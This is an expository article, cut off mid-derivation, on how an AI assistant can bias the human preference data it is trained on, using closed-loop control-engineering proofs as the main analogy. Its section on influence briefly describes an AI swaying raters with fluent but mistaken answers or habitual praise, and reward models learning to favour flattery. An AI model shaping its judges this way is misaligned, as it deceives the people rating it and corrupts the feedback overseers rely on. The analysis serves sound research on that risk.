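# Bias in learning human preferences from feedback that the AI has shaped

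## How an AI comes to shape the feedback it learns from

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements. People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they preferred more likely. The assistant usually wrote those answers itself, and it may also have affected which answers people saw or what they believed when they judged them. *AI-shaped feedback* means human judgements whose content or selection depends on what the AI being trained did earlier. Such feedback may bias estimates of what people want, because the AI helped produce the data. Control engineers met the same difficulty when they tried to model a machine from records made while its controller was running, and a household thermostat is the simplest example.

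### A room with a perfect thermostat

Suppose a thermostat holds a room at exactly 20 degrees. Each unit of heating warms the room by one degree, and without heating the room would be at the outdoor temperature. The thermostat supplies 15 units when it is 5 degrees outside and 8 units when it is 12. An analyst who has only the heating log and the indoor temperature sees that heating varies widely while the temperature stays constant, and concludes that heating has no effect. An analyst who also has the outdoor temperature sees that heating rises exactly as the outdoor temperature falls, and could wrongly conclude that the heating cools the air outside.

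The economist Milton Friedman used this analogy for a central bank that controls the money supply. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) credits Rowe with spreading it as a general lesson about correlation and causation.

Engineers call the thermostat a *controller*, a rule that uses past outputs (here, room temperatures) to set the next input (heating). The weather is a *disturbance*, an influence on the output that the analyst has not measured. Data recorded while the input responds to the output are *closed-loop data*, and data recorded without that response are *open-loop*.

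The same problem arises with an imperfect thermostat. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller working against a randomly drifting disturbance for 1,000 seconds, in steps of a thousandth of a second. The correlation between the controller's action and the quantity it controlled was 0.002, even though the action directly affects that quantity. The correlation between the action and the disturbance was −0.999, even though the disturbance reaches the controller only through the controlled quantity. These figures changed only in the third decimal place across repeated runs, so a longer record would not have solved the problem.

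An analyst can sometimes still estimate effects correctly despite feedback. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), a classroom exercise, gives the analyst a record of the outdoor temperature and makes the household slightly careless in setting its heating and cooling system. An ordinary regression of indoor temperature on outdoor temperature and the system's setting then correctly shows that the two have equal and opposite effects. This works because the analyst can see what the household was reacting to, and because the setting sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to the weather.

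### How comparisons become behaviour

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a standard way to train a language model on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for a language model to imitate. The result was an initial *policy*, the AI's rule for producing answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, models trained this way then wrote several answers, which the contractors ranked.

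A ranking does not tell a training algorithm how good a new answer is. The next step is therefore to fit a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of A minus the score of B.

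If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then d is 1 and the probability that a judge picks A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference between scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer one point above the other answer and 1.31 if it scored it one point below.

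Policy training comes next, and no human takes part in it. The policy answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started.

A developer can stop there or repeat the process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which can gather more during training. *Online preference learning* in this sense alternates between collecting comparisons on the current policy's answers and refitting. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a round in which the developer updates a pair of policies using every comparison so far, then collects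 a large batch of new comparisons, each between the two policies' answers to a randomly drawn prompt. The answers that people compare in round ten therefore depend on what people preferred in rounds one to nine, which makes the data closed-loop. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), developers who work this way have typically repeated the process weekly.

Developers have a good reason to let an AI shape the feedback it learns from, because doing so can produce an assistant that people prefer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of data on answers that good. So they had their best current policy write new answers for crowdworkers to compare, mixed those comparisons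 with the old ones, and retrained their models. To check that the gain did not come just from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other held about 15,000 from that collection, 15,000 on answers that a reward model had ranked best of several, and 15,000 from the online cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

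The practice continues, although outsiders can see little of it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid workers. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows how developers balance human judgements against those of other AI systems when training the latest models. He adds that developers widely assume comparisons work best on answers from the model being trained, but that the evidence for this is not well documented.

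### Bias, consistency and identifiability

*Bias* has only its statistical meaning here. An estimate is biased if it is wrong on average or in the limit. For example, a company that asks only its current subscribers how much they like its assistant will overestimate how much everyone who tried it liked it. An *unwanted trait* is an undesirable feature of a model's answers, such as flattery or padding, and it can appear without any bias. If judges do choose the flattering answer more often, a reward model that scores flattery highly has estimated their choices correctly, and the mistake is to treat those choices as a measure of what is good for the judges.

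An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true value as the data grow without limit. In the pair of answers above, judges prefer A 73% of the time. After three comparisons, there is nearly a 40% chance that A has won all of them, which would make the best-fitting score gap infinite. After 100,000 comparisons, the fitted gap will be very close to the true value of 1. More data reduce this kind of error, but they would not correct the subscriber survey, where a million replies would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

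A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) treats identification as a question to settle before choosing a method, because no consistent estimator exists for a quantity that the data cannot determine. With the perfect thermostat, the separate effects of heating and outdoor temperature on the room are not identifiable, even if the analyst records the weather. Heating always equals 20 minus the outdoor temperature, so the two never vary independently. If the analyst adjusts the constant term, the log fits perfectly whether a unit of heating and a degree of outdoor warmth each add zero, one or five degrees to the room. Another ten years of records would not distinguish these models, because heating would still follow the same formula.

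Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, makes the general point that larger samples sharpen the conclusions a researcher can already reach, but new kinds of conclusion need either new knowledge or a different way of collecting data. Here it would be enough for the analyst to know that an unheated room takes on the outdoor temperature. Each extra degree outdoors must then add one degree to the room's temperature, and so must each unit of heating.

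An estimate can also be inconsistent because the method is wrong, even when the data are adequate. In the classroom exercise with the careless household, suppose the slips are a tenth as large as the swings in the weather. If an analyst leaves the weather out of the regression, the estimate will converge to about one hundredth of the true effect as the record grows. Including the weather removes the inconsistency.

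*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) shows that, under the Bradley–Terry model, scores can be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing how well they fit the comparisons. The absolute level of a score is therefore not identifiable. This is harmless when a policy chooses among answers to one prompt, because it needs only the differences between their scores. The data determine those differences under suitable conditions, but may not if the AI's influence on the data breaks those conditions.

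### Selection, bundling, confounding and influence

The AI can enter its own training data in four ways, which may occur together.

*Selection* means the AI determines what people compare. If a policy never writes a certain kind of answer, nobody can prefer it. The effect builds up in longer conversations because, as Lambert describes, the dialogue normally continues from the answer the judge chose. RLHF also tends to make a policy's answers less varied. Anthropic's researchers worried in 2022 that this would narrow the data from their online cycle, and partly countered it by giving crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

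The same project shows the effect of a gap in the comparisons, although in this case people created the gap. When collecting data on harmful requests, the researchers asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers. As a result, their models never learned what a skilful reply to such a request looks like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Many early policies advised users to seek therapy when they expressed even mild displeasure. The researchers attributed this to training too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and thought it unsurprising given how they had collected the data.

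Such gaps are hard to notice for the reason Manski gives in his account of extrapolation. Two models that agree wherever there are data can still disagree everywhere else, and no test on those data will tell them apart. Whether selection also distorts the scores of answers that people did see is a separate question.

*Bundling* means that features of the AI's answers occur together, so a preference for one looks like a preference for the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and brevity. Complete answers tend to be long, and if a policy almost never writes one that is both complete and short, it is hard to tell from the comparisons which quality judges care about. Bundling can also teach a reward model to favour unwanted traits. This happened in the experiments of *Alignment Tampering* (2026), where the policy's better answers tended to have such traits.

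*Confounding* occurs when an unrecorded characteristic of the person, called a *confounder*, affects both how the AI responds and how the person judges the response. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. As an invented illustration, suppose that experts are half of all users and prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Users as a whole then prefer the technical answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score advantage of 0.2. But if experts supply 90% of the comparisons that involve a technical answer, it wins 75% of them and the fitted advantage is 1.1. A reward model without a record of expertise would therefore overestimate how much users in general prefer jargon.

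An unrecorded state does not always do this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider paid judges who work under strain. They let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the judge's state, so the reward model is fitted to an average over whatever states were present. States that vary independently around a stable preference add noise that averages out in a larger dataset, but the effect of a persistent strain that pushes judgements in the same direction remains however much data is collected. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not measure the size of the effect. Strain alone is also not confounding in the sense used here, which requires the AI's answers to vary with the strain, as they might if tired people typed curt prompts and got curt replies.

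*Influence* means that the AI changes what the person believes or wants. A fluent but mistaken explanation may convince a reader, who then marks it as the better answer. Someone whose drafts an assistant has praised for months may come to expect praise. The AI causes influence, whereas a confounder is already present when the AI responds to it. In the thermostat example, influence would be a warm room gradually leading the occupants to turn up the dial. The usual fitting method treats every comparison as a noisy reading of one fixed preference. When influence changes that preference, someone has to decide whether to estimate what the person wanted before or after the change. The records seldom help because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe, preference datasets usually lack any history of what a judge had seen earlier.

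Engineers and economists have two long-standing remedies for data of this kind. One is *excitation*, which is variation in the input that does not come from the feedback, usually added on purpose and at random. A householder could toss a coin every hour and turn the furnace up or down accordingly, whatever the weather. For an assistant, the equivalent might be choosing at random which version of the model answers. The other remedy is an *instrument*, a variable that changes the input, is unrelated to the disturbance, and affects the output only through the input. A fuel price that changes on dates fixed long in advance might work, if the household heats less when fuel is expensive and does nothing else differently. The remaining questions are in which of the four cases the usual Bradley–Terry estimate fails, and whether added variation or an instrument can repair it.

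## Proofs from control engineering: what feedback hides

A perfect thermostat keeps the temperature constant however much heat it has to supply, so heating looks useless in its records. Most controllers are imperfect, and their records mix the effect of the input on the output with the controller's response to the output. Control engineers have worked out how large an error this causes in estimates of the input's effect, when the error disappears, and when no method can remove it without new data or outside knowledge.

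### Least squares in the smallest loop

Take a system with one input u and one output y, and measure everything as a deviation from its average. Two equations hold at the same moment:

y = βu + v

u = −ky + r

The analyst wants to know β, the effect of the input. The disturbance is v. The number k is the strength of the controller, which pushes against any deviation in the output. The last term, r, is the part of the input that does not come from feedback, such as a householder's occasional whim, and it is independent of v. Solving the two equations together gives:

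y = (βr + v) / (1 + βk)

u = (r − kv) / (1 + βk)

The −kv in the second line causes the problem. When a disturbance raises the output, the controller lowers the input, so the input and the disturbance move in opposite directions. A regression of y on u then attributes part of the disturbance's effect to the input.

The least-squares slope is the average of u times y, divided by the average of u squared. Since r and v are independent, their cross terms average to zero, and the factor (1 + βk)² cancels. Writing σr² and σv² for the variances of r and v, the slope tends to

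(βσr² − kσv²) / (σr² + k²σv²).

With β = 2, k = 1 and equal variances, the estimate is 0.5, a quarter of the true effect. If the variance of r is half that of v, the estimate is zero and the input seems to have no effect.

Without r, the formula gives −1/k, which is −1 here. A disturbance of 3 then produces an output of 1 and an input of −1, and a disturbance of 6 produces an output of 2 and an input of −2. Every point lies on the line y = −u, which is the controller's rule rearranged, so the analyst has measured the controller and learned nothing about β.

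Between these extremes, the estimate is a weighted average of β and −1/k. The weights are the shares of the input's variance that come from r and from the disturbance, respectively. If r supplies 90% of the variance, the estimate is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, so the error is small when little of the variance comes from the disturbance.

The same thing happens in systems with memory, where past inputs keep affecting the output. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, point out that methods based on correlations or frequency spectra return the inverse of the feedback when nothing else moves the input. In the general case, the weighting happens separately at each frequency, following a formula in Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*. So if a controller reacts mainly to slow disturbances, an analyst may estimate the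 effect of fast changes well and that of slow changes badly.

### Many models that fit one record

In the loop above, an analyst who had also recorded r could have used a better method. Sometimes, though, the effect is not identifiable, as with the perfect thermostat. Gustavsson and colleagues give a small example:

y(t) + a·y(t−1) = b·u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = g·y(t)

Here part of the output carries over from one time step to the next, the input acts one step later, and e(t) is a fresh disturbance that nobody could predict from earlier data. The controller simply multiplies the current output by g. Putting the second equation into the first gives

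y(t) = (bg − a)·y(t−1) + e(t).

The record therefore determines bg − a, but not a and b separately. Adding any number γ to b and γg to a gives a model that fits exactly as well as the true one.

Suppose a = −0.8, b = 1 and g = −0.5. The carry-over under control is then 1 × (−0.5) + 0.8 = 0.3. Taking γ = 1 gives a = −1.3 and b = 2, and the carry-over is 2 × (−0.5) + 1.3, which is again 0.3. The models disagree as soon as someone changes the controller:

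| Model | Effect of the input (b) | Carry-over with g = −0.5 | Carry-over with the controller off | Carry-over with g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| True model (γ = 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| γ = 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

If the controller is switched off, a deviation actually shrinks by a fifth at each step. The model with γ = 1 implies it would grow by 30% at each step, making the system unstable. The model with γ = −1 implies that the input never had any effect.

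Even an analyst who knows the controller, g = −0.5, has only one equation, −0.5b − a = 0.3, for two unknowns. The analyst could solve for b if a were known, or for both using data from a period under a different g, which would supply a second equation.

### A fixed controller with no added signal

The example fails because its controller is so simple. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives the exact condition for identifiability in a linear system with one input and one output. It assumes that the controller is linear, never changes and adds no noise, and that no outside signal enters the loop.

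The condition compares the memory of the controller with that of the system. Let nA be the number of past outputs that affect the current output, and nB the number of past inputs that do. Let k now stand for any delay beyond the usual one step before an input takes effect. The controller uses the current output, nG earlier outputs and nF of its own earlier inputs. The system is identifiable if and only if

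max(nF − nB, nG + k − nA) ≥ nP.

nP is the number of factors that cancel between the equation for the disturbance and the equation for the whole loop. It is zero if the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier ones. The analyst must also know the true orders and delay, and use a model that matches them.

In the example above, nA and nB are 1 and everything else is zero. The left side is −1, so the condition fails. Now let the input take one step longer to act. The true system becomes y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) + u(t−2) + e(t), and with the controller in place

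y(t) = 0.8y(t−1) − 0.5y(t−2) + e(t).

The record now determines two numbers, 0.8 and −0.5. Since g is −0.5, the effect of the input must be 1. A controller that also used the previous output would give a similar result without the extra delay. In *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification*, Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković explain that, in general, when disturbances are the only source of variation, identifiability depends on how complex the controller is compared with the system.

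Very good control can make matters worse. Engineers sometimes use a minimum-variance controller, which keeps the output as steady as possible. Gustavsson and colleagues show that, under this controller, the condition requires an extra delay of at least nC + 1 steps, where nC is the number of earlier shocks that still affect the current disturbance. A system whose input acts after the usual single step never meets this requirement.

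Nobody can check from the record afterwards whether the system was identifiable. Gustavsson and colleagues, who credit Bohlin with the point, explain why. The controller makes one combination of inputs and outputs equal to zero at every moment, so an analyst can add any multiple of that combination to a model without changing the fit. In the example with the longer delay, u(t−1) + 0.5y(t−1) is always zero. Adding it to the true equation gives

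y(t) = 1.3y(t−1) + u(t−1) + u(t−2) + e(t).

This model also fits perfectly, but its input starts to act after one step instead of two. An analyst who assumed a two-step delay would get a single, correct answer, while one who allowed for a one-step delay would find endless answers that fit equally well. The right assumption can't be determined from the record, so the analyst has to get it from another source, such as the physics of the machine.

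Counting orders can also mislead if terms cancel. In *Conditions for Identifiability Using Routine Operating Data for a First-Order ARX Process*, Shardt and Huang simulated a simple process under a controller with one step of memory, using 1,000 runs of 10,000 data points. A later version of the order condition held throughout. Yet for one family of controllers, the estimates became effectively infinite when the process parameter was −13/18, even though the loop stayed stable. Two factors cancelled at that value, and the estimates were visibly biased close to it. Exact cancellations are rare, but estimates are also poor near them, so a system can satisfy the condition and still be very hard to estimate.

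### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Gustavsson and colleagues sort the methods for closed-loop data into three groups, and the smallest loop is enough to show how they differ.

In the *direct* method, the analyst ignores the feedback and fits a model of y given u, as if somebody had chosen the input freely. In the smallest loop, this is the regression that gave 0.5.

The *indirect* method starts from r, so the analyst must have recorded it. A regression of y on r is free of bias, because r is independent of the disturbance. Its slope is the response of the whole loop:

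T = β / (1 + βk)

With β = 2 and k = 1, T is 2/3. An analyst who knows k can then solve for the effect of the input, β = T / (1 − kT) = (2/3) / (1/3) = 2. But any error in the assumed k carries over into the estimate of β. Assuming that k is 0.9 gives an estimate of 1.67, and assuming that it is 1.1 gives 2.5.

The *joint input-output* method treats both u and y as outputs of the loop. In its simplest form, the analyst regresses each of them on r. The slope for y is 2/3 and the slope for u is 1/(1 + βk) = 1/3. Their ratio gives β = 2 without the analyst knowing k. This is the same as an instrumental-variable estimate with r as the instrument. Some joint methods do not need a record of r and instead model u and y together as the product of unseen shocks. Gustavsson and colleagues note that this suits economic data, where nobody can open or adjust the feedback loop.

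| Method | What the analyst needs | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | u and y | A delay in the loop, a correct noise model and enough variation in the input | A wrong noise model causes bias |
| Indirect | r, y and the controller | r being independent of the disturbance | Errors in the assumed controller carry over |
| Joint | r, u and y in most versions | r being independent of the disturbance | Estimates are usually less precise than with the direct method |

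None of these methods overcomes a lack of identifiability. Pelckmans (2010) notes in *System Identification, Lecture 8* that the conditions for identifiability are the same for all three, although their estimates from a given record can differ. In the 1976 example there is no r, so the indirect method can start only from the response to disturbances, which is the 0.3 that the analyst already had.

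Tight control also makes the estimates less precise. In the joint method, the analyst divides by the response of u to r. This response is 1/3 with k = 1 but 1/19 with k = 9, and the smaller the divisor, the more a small error in it changes the ratio. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024) derives the general result for weak noise, separately at each frequency. For both the direct and the indirect estimates in the paper, halving the response of u to r roughly quadruples the variance if the noise and the outside signal stay the same. Estimates are therefore least precise at the frequencies where control is tightest. With a finite record, the variance may even be infinite, because noise can bring the divisor arbitrarily close to zero.

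### Why the direct method can work, and what the noise model does

The direct method fails in the smallest loop, but under three conditions it is consistent even when there is feedback, and the proof is short.

Engineers usually fit such models by the *prediction-error method*, which chooses the model whose one-step-ahead predictions have the smallest average squared error. Suppose that the true output is y(t) = p(t) + e(t). Here p(t) is the best possible prediction from earlier data, and e(t) is a fresh shock. A rival model predicts q(t) instead, so its error is e(t) + p(t) − q(t). Because the shock is independent of everything earlier, the rival's average squared error is

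variance of e + average of (p − q)².

No model can have a mean squared prediction error below the variance of e, and only models whose predictions match those of the true system reach that minimum. The argument does not depend on how the controller chose the input, so it still holds under feedback.

The first condition is a delay in the loop. Either the input must take at least one step to affect the output, or the controller must take at least one step to react. Without a delay, the current input responds to the current shock, but the proof requires the two to be independent. The smallest loop has no delay, which is why the regression failed there.

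The input must also vary enough that a wrong model makes different predictions from the true one. The 1976 example does not meet this condition, because its p and q are equal for every value of γ.

The proof's remaining condition is a correct *noise model*, the part of the model that describes how the disturbance at one moment depends on earlier disturbances. Cold weather tends to persist, for instance, so today's disturbance to a house's temperature partly predicts tomorrow's. The leftover error is a fresh shock only if the noise model captures this persistence correctly.

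A small calculation shows what happens otherwise. Let the input act after one step with an effect of 0.5, and let half of each disturbance persist:

y(t) = 0.5u(t−1) + v(t)

v(t) = 0.5v(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = −y(t) + r(t)

Suppose that r is fresh at each step and has the same variance as v. If an analyst regresses y(t) on u(t−1) alone, the estimate tends to 0.31 instead of 0.5. The one-step delay does not prevent this bias, because the input at time t−1 includes a reaction to the disturbance at that time, and half of that disturbance remains one step later. Without r, the estimate would tend to exactly zero.

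The repair is to put the persistence into the model. The earlier disturbance equals y(t−1) − 0.5u(t−2), and substituting this gives

y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + 0.5u(t−1) − 0.25u(t−2) + e(t).

The leftover error is now a fresh shock, so a regression on all three earlier quantities gives the correct coefficient of 0.5 on u(t−1) from the same record, with the same feedback. Without feedback, the analyst could have ignored the persistence without biasing the estimate, because the input would have been unrelated to the disturbance at any time.

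Enqvist demonstrates this with 10,000 samples from a simulated loop. A model that described the system correctly but left out the noise gave a biased estimate. Adding a noise model of the right form made the estimate accurate. In practice the right form is seldom known, and one option is to fit a very long model and then simplify it. In the same simulation, a model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was fairly accurate, and reducing it to a simple model made it more accurate.

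Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, studied what determines the size of this bias. In the version that Enqvist gives, the squared bias at each frequency is a product of three quantities:

- the variance of the fresh shocks relative to the strength of the input;
- the share of the input's variation that comes from disturbances by way of the feedback;
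- the squared error in the noise model.

If any of the three is close to zero while the others stay moderate, the bias is small. An analyst can therefore get a good estimate with a poor noise model when most of the input's variation comes from outside the loop, or under strong feedback when the noise model is accurate.

The indirect method does not need an accurate noise model, because r is unrelated to the disturbance however long the disturbance persists. Still, it is closely related to the direct method. Forssell and Ljung's survey, *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), shows that most closed-loop methods amount to fitting the same kind of model with different parameterizations of the system and the noise. Ljung and Forssell derive the indirect method by asking how to build the noise model so that the direct method has no bias.

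When its conditions hold, the direct method is normally the most precise of the three, and feedback need not reduce its accuracy. Gustavsson and colleagues compared experiments on a simple system whose output variance had to stay below a limit. The most informative experiments used feedback, and inputs chosen without feedback could match them only in a degenerate case. This is because a controller that reduces the effect of disturbances on the output leaves more room within the limit for deliberate variation.

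### Nonlinear systems

These proofs assume that the system and controller are linear, meaning that doubling a signal doubles the response. Recent work replaces the linear model with a neural network, and the indirect method's guarantee no longer holds in that case.

In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the loop's output from the outside signal r. They then combine the network with a copy of the known controller to recover the system. This calculation is approximate if the loop is both nonlinear and noisy, because the noise then doesn't drop out exactly.

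Noise does not average out when a system's response is curved. Suppose a system receives r plus noise that the controller has passed on, and the noise averages zero. If the system doubles its input, the average output is 2r, as it would be without noise. If the system squares its input, the average output is r² plus the variance of the noise. A model whose only input is r will include that variance as part of the system's behaviour.

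Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* that the remaining bias of the indirect method is of second order in the noise, so halving a small noise cuts the bias to about a quarter. The bias also depends on how sharply the responses of the system and controller curve. They contrast this with the direct method, where the input and the leftover error both contain the noise at first order. However, the bias in the smallest loop also falls to about a quarter when a small noise is halved, so the contrast is easy to overstate. The advantage of the indirect method is that it removes the part of the bias that arises even in a linear loop, leaving only the part due to curvature.

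The two papers test the methods on a simulated robot that moves in a plane against drag while a controller steers it to a target. Boroujeni and colleagues varied the strength of the outside signal. With a weak signal, the mean squared error of predictions without the controller was 6.7 for the indirect method, 11.5 for a direct method that also used the knowledge that the controller stabilizes the robot, and 17.7 for an ordinary direct fit. With a signal five times as strong, the errors were 2.7, 3.9 and 16.2. Most of the gap between the first two methods closed when the input varied more.

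Meroi and colleagues instead varied the noise, which persisted from step to step. They scored each model's predictions without the controller on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average position. As the noise rose from 0.1 to 2, the direct method's score fell from 82.9 to −7.0, while the indirect method's fell from 86.7 to 60.9. The direct model's errors also correlated with the noise (0.28), a sign that it had learned some of the noise as if it were the robot's behaviour. Noisier training data would make any estimate less precise, so the drop in the indirect method's score does not measure its bias alone.

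Another of their tests had no noise but a very weak outside signal. The direct model still passed when checked with the controller running, but scored −28 when it had to predict the robot's movements without the controller. As in the 1976 example, good predictions under the existing controller were no evidence that the model would be right under another.

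## Proofs from control engineering: how added signals and instruments repair the estimate

Least squares gives a biased estimate in the smallest loop because the input depends on the disturbance. The outside signal r does not depend on the disturbance, so an analyst who has recorded r can use it as an instrument. Engineers have worked out how strong and how varied such a signal has to be.

### The instrument and its variance

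In the loop y = βu + v, u = −ky + r, the joint method already gave β exactly, whatever the controller does. In terms of covariances, this instrumental-variable estimate is the covariance of r with the output divided by that of r with the input. With sums over the N observations in a record, it becomes:

estimate = Σry / Σru = β + Σrv / Σru.

The sum Σrv averages zero and has variance Nσr²σv². In a long record, Σru is close to Nσr²/(1 + βk). The large-sample variance of the estimate is therefore

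σv²(1 + βk)² / (Nσr²).

With β = 2, k = 1 and σv² = 1, this is 9/N if σr² is 1 and 900/N if σr² is 0.01. After 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.03 with the strong signal and 0.3 with the weak one. To reduce it to 0.1, the analyst needs 900 observations with the strong signal and 90,000 with the weak one. Least squares on the weak-signal data would look far more precise, with a standard error of 0.003 after 10,000 observations, but it would converge to −0.97 instead of the true value of 2.

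A weak instrument can fail altogether in a short record. With σr² = 0.01 and 100 observations, Σru has the wrong sign in about one in six records, and the estimate can then be almost anything.

Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, derive the general version for linear systems with memory, when both the record and the model order are large. At each frequency, only the part of the input that comes from r reduces the variance of the estimate. In the smallest loop with σr² = 1, r supplies half of the input's variance, so the estimate has twice the variance of one from an open-loop experiment with the same total input variance. With σr² = 0.01, it has 101 times the variance. The formula is the same for the direct method and the indirect methods in the paper, so the direct method's usual advantage in precision disappears for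 models of very high order. The advantage returns if the analyst knows the noise model exactly, because all of the input's variation then helps reduce the variance of the estimate, but Gevers and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

### Persistent excitation

Estimating a system with memory also requires a signal that varies in enough different ways. Suppose there is no feedback, and an input has an effect b₁ after one step and b₂ after two. If the experimenter holds the input constant, the data determine only the sum b₁ + b₂. If the input flips between +1 and −1 at every step, the data determine only the difference. If a coin toss chooses between +1 and −1 at each step, the data determine both effects, because the input sometimes repeats and sometimes flips.

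Engineers express this through *persistent excitation*. A signal is persistently exciting of order m if, for every set of m fixed weights that are not all zero, the squared weighted sum of m consecutive values has a positive long-run average. A nonzero constant has order 1 but not 2, because the difference between two consecutive values is always zero. A sine wave normally has order 2 but not 3, because each value is a fixed weighted sum of the previous two. Independent coin tosses have every order.

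The variation must also be persistent. *Instrumental Variables based DREM for Online Asymptotic Identification of Perturbed Linear Systems* (Glushchenko and Lastochkin, 2023) uses a continuous-time definition that requires a fixed length of time such that every window of that length, however late in the record, contains at least a minimum amount of variation in every combination of the explanatory variables. Experimenting only at the start does not meet this definition.

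### Added inputs or switched controllers

Gustavsson and colleagues give a theorem on how much excitation a loop needs. Let the system have nu inputs and ny outputs. The experimenter uses s linear controllers in turn, each for a fixed share of the time, and may add nr signals from outside. Under controller number i, the input is

u(t) = Fi·y(t) + Ki·r(t),

where Fi describes the feedback and Ki describes how the added signals reach the input. The theorem assumes that there is a delay somewhere in the loop, that r is persistently exciting of every finite order, and that the analyst uses the direct prediction-error method. The system is then identifiable, with any linear model class that contains it, if and only if the matrix

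| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | … | Ks | F₁ | … | Fs |
| 0 | … | 0 | I | … | I |

has rank nu + ny at almost every frequency. (I is the identity matrix.)

This is easy to check with one input and one output. For a single controller with an added signal, the determinant is K₁, which does not depend on the feedback F₁ and is nonzero as long as the signal reaches the input. For two controllers without an added signal, the determinant is F₁ − F₂, which is nonzero as long as the controllers differ.

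The same holds for larger systems. With as many independent added signals as inputs, the system is identifiable whatever the feedback. Without any added signal, an experimenter with nu inputs and ny outputs must switch between at least 1 + nu/ny controllers, because the matrix otherwise has too few columns. One input and one output require two controllers, and two inputs and one output require three. If the experimenter both adds nr signals and switches controllers, the minimum is (ny + nu)/(ny + nr). Some sets of controllers that meet the minimum still fail to make the system identifiable, but a suitable set always exists.

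Switching between two values of g repairs the 1976 example, in which infinitely many models fit equally well. Under g = −0.5, the record gave −0.5b − a = 0.3. A period under g = −1 would give −b − a = −0.2. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 1, and then a = −0.8. The analyst does not need to know the two values of g or the date of the switch. An ordinary regression on the pooled record recovers a and b, because the input is no longer a fixed multiple of the output.

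The direct method does not need a record of r either, so random noise inside the controller can serve as excitation, whereas an instrumental-variable estimate needs the recorded signal. But the direct method needs a delay in the loop, and the smallest loop has none. Without r, switching k from 1 to 2 in that loop would only put the data on two lines, with slopes of −1 and −0.5. A regression would return a slope between those two, although the true effect is 2.

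Switching between controllers is attractive in practice when an added signal would push the output beyond what a plant can tolerate. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that it may be easier to find several acceptable controllers than one good enough to allow for extra noise.

### Instruments for systems with memory

An instrument also removes the bias in the earlier loop, y(t) = 0.5u(t−1) + v(t) with u(t) = −y(t) + r(t), where half of each disturbance carried over to the next step. In that loop, r was drawn independently at each step with the same variance as v, and a regression of y(t) on u(t−1) converged to 0.31. With r(t−1) as the instrument for u(t−1), the estimate converges to the true coefficient, 0.5, without a noise model.

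For a model with several coefficients, write the explanatory variables as a vector φ(t), the coefficients as θ and the remaining error as w(t), so that y(t) = φ(t)ᵀθ + w(t). The analyst chooses a vector of instruments ζ(t) of the same length and computes

estimate = (Σζφᵀ)⁻¹ Σζy = θ + (Σζφᵀ)⁻¹ Σζw.

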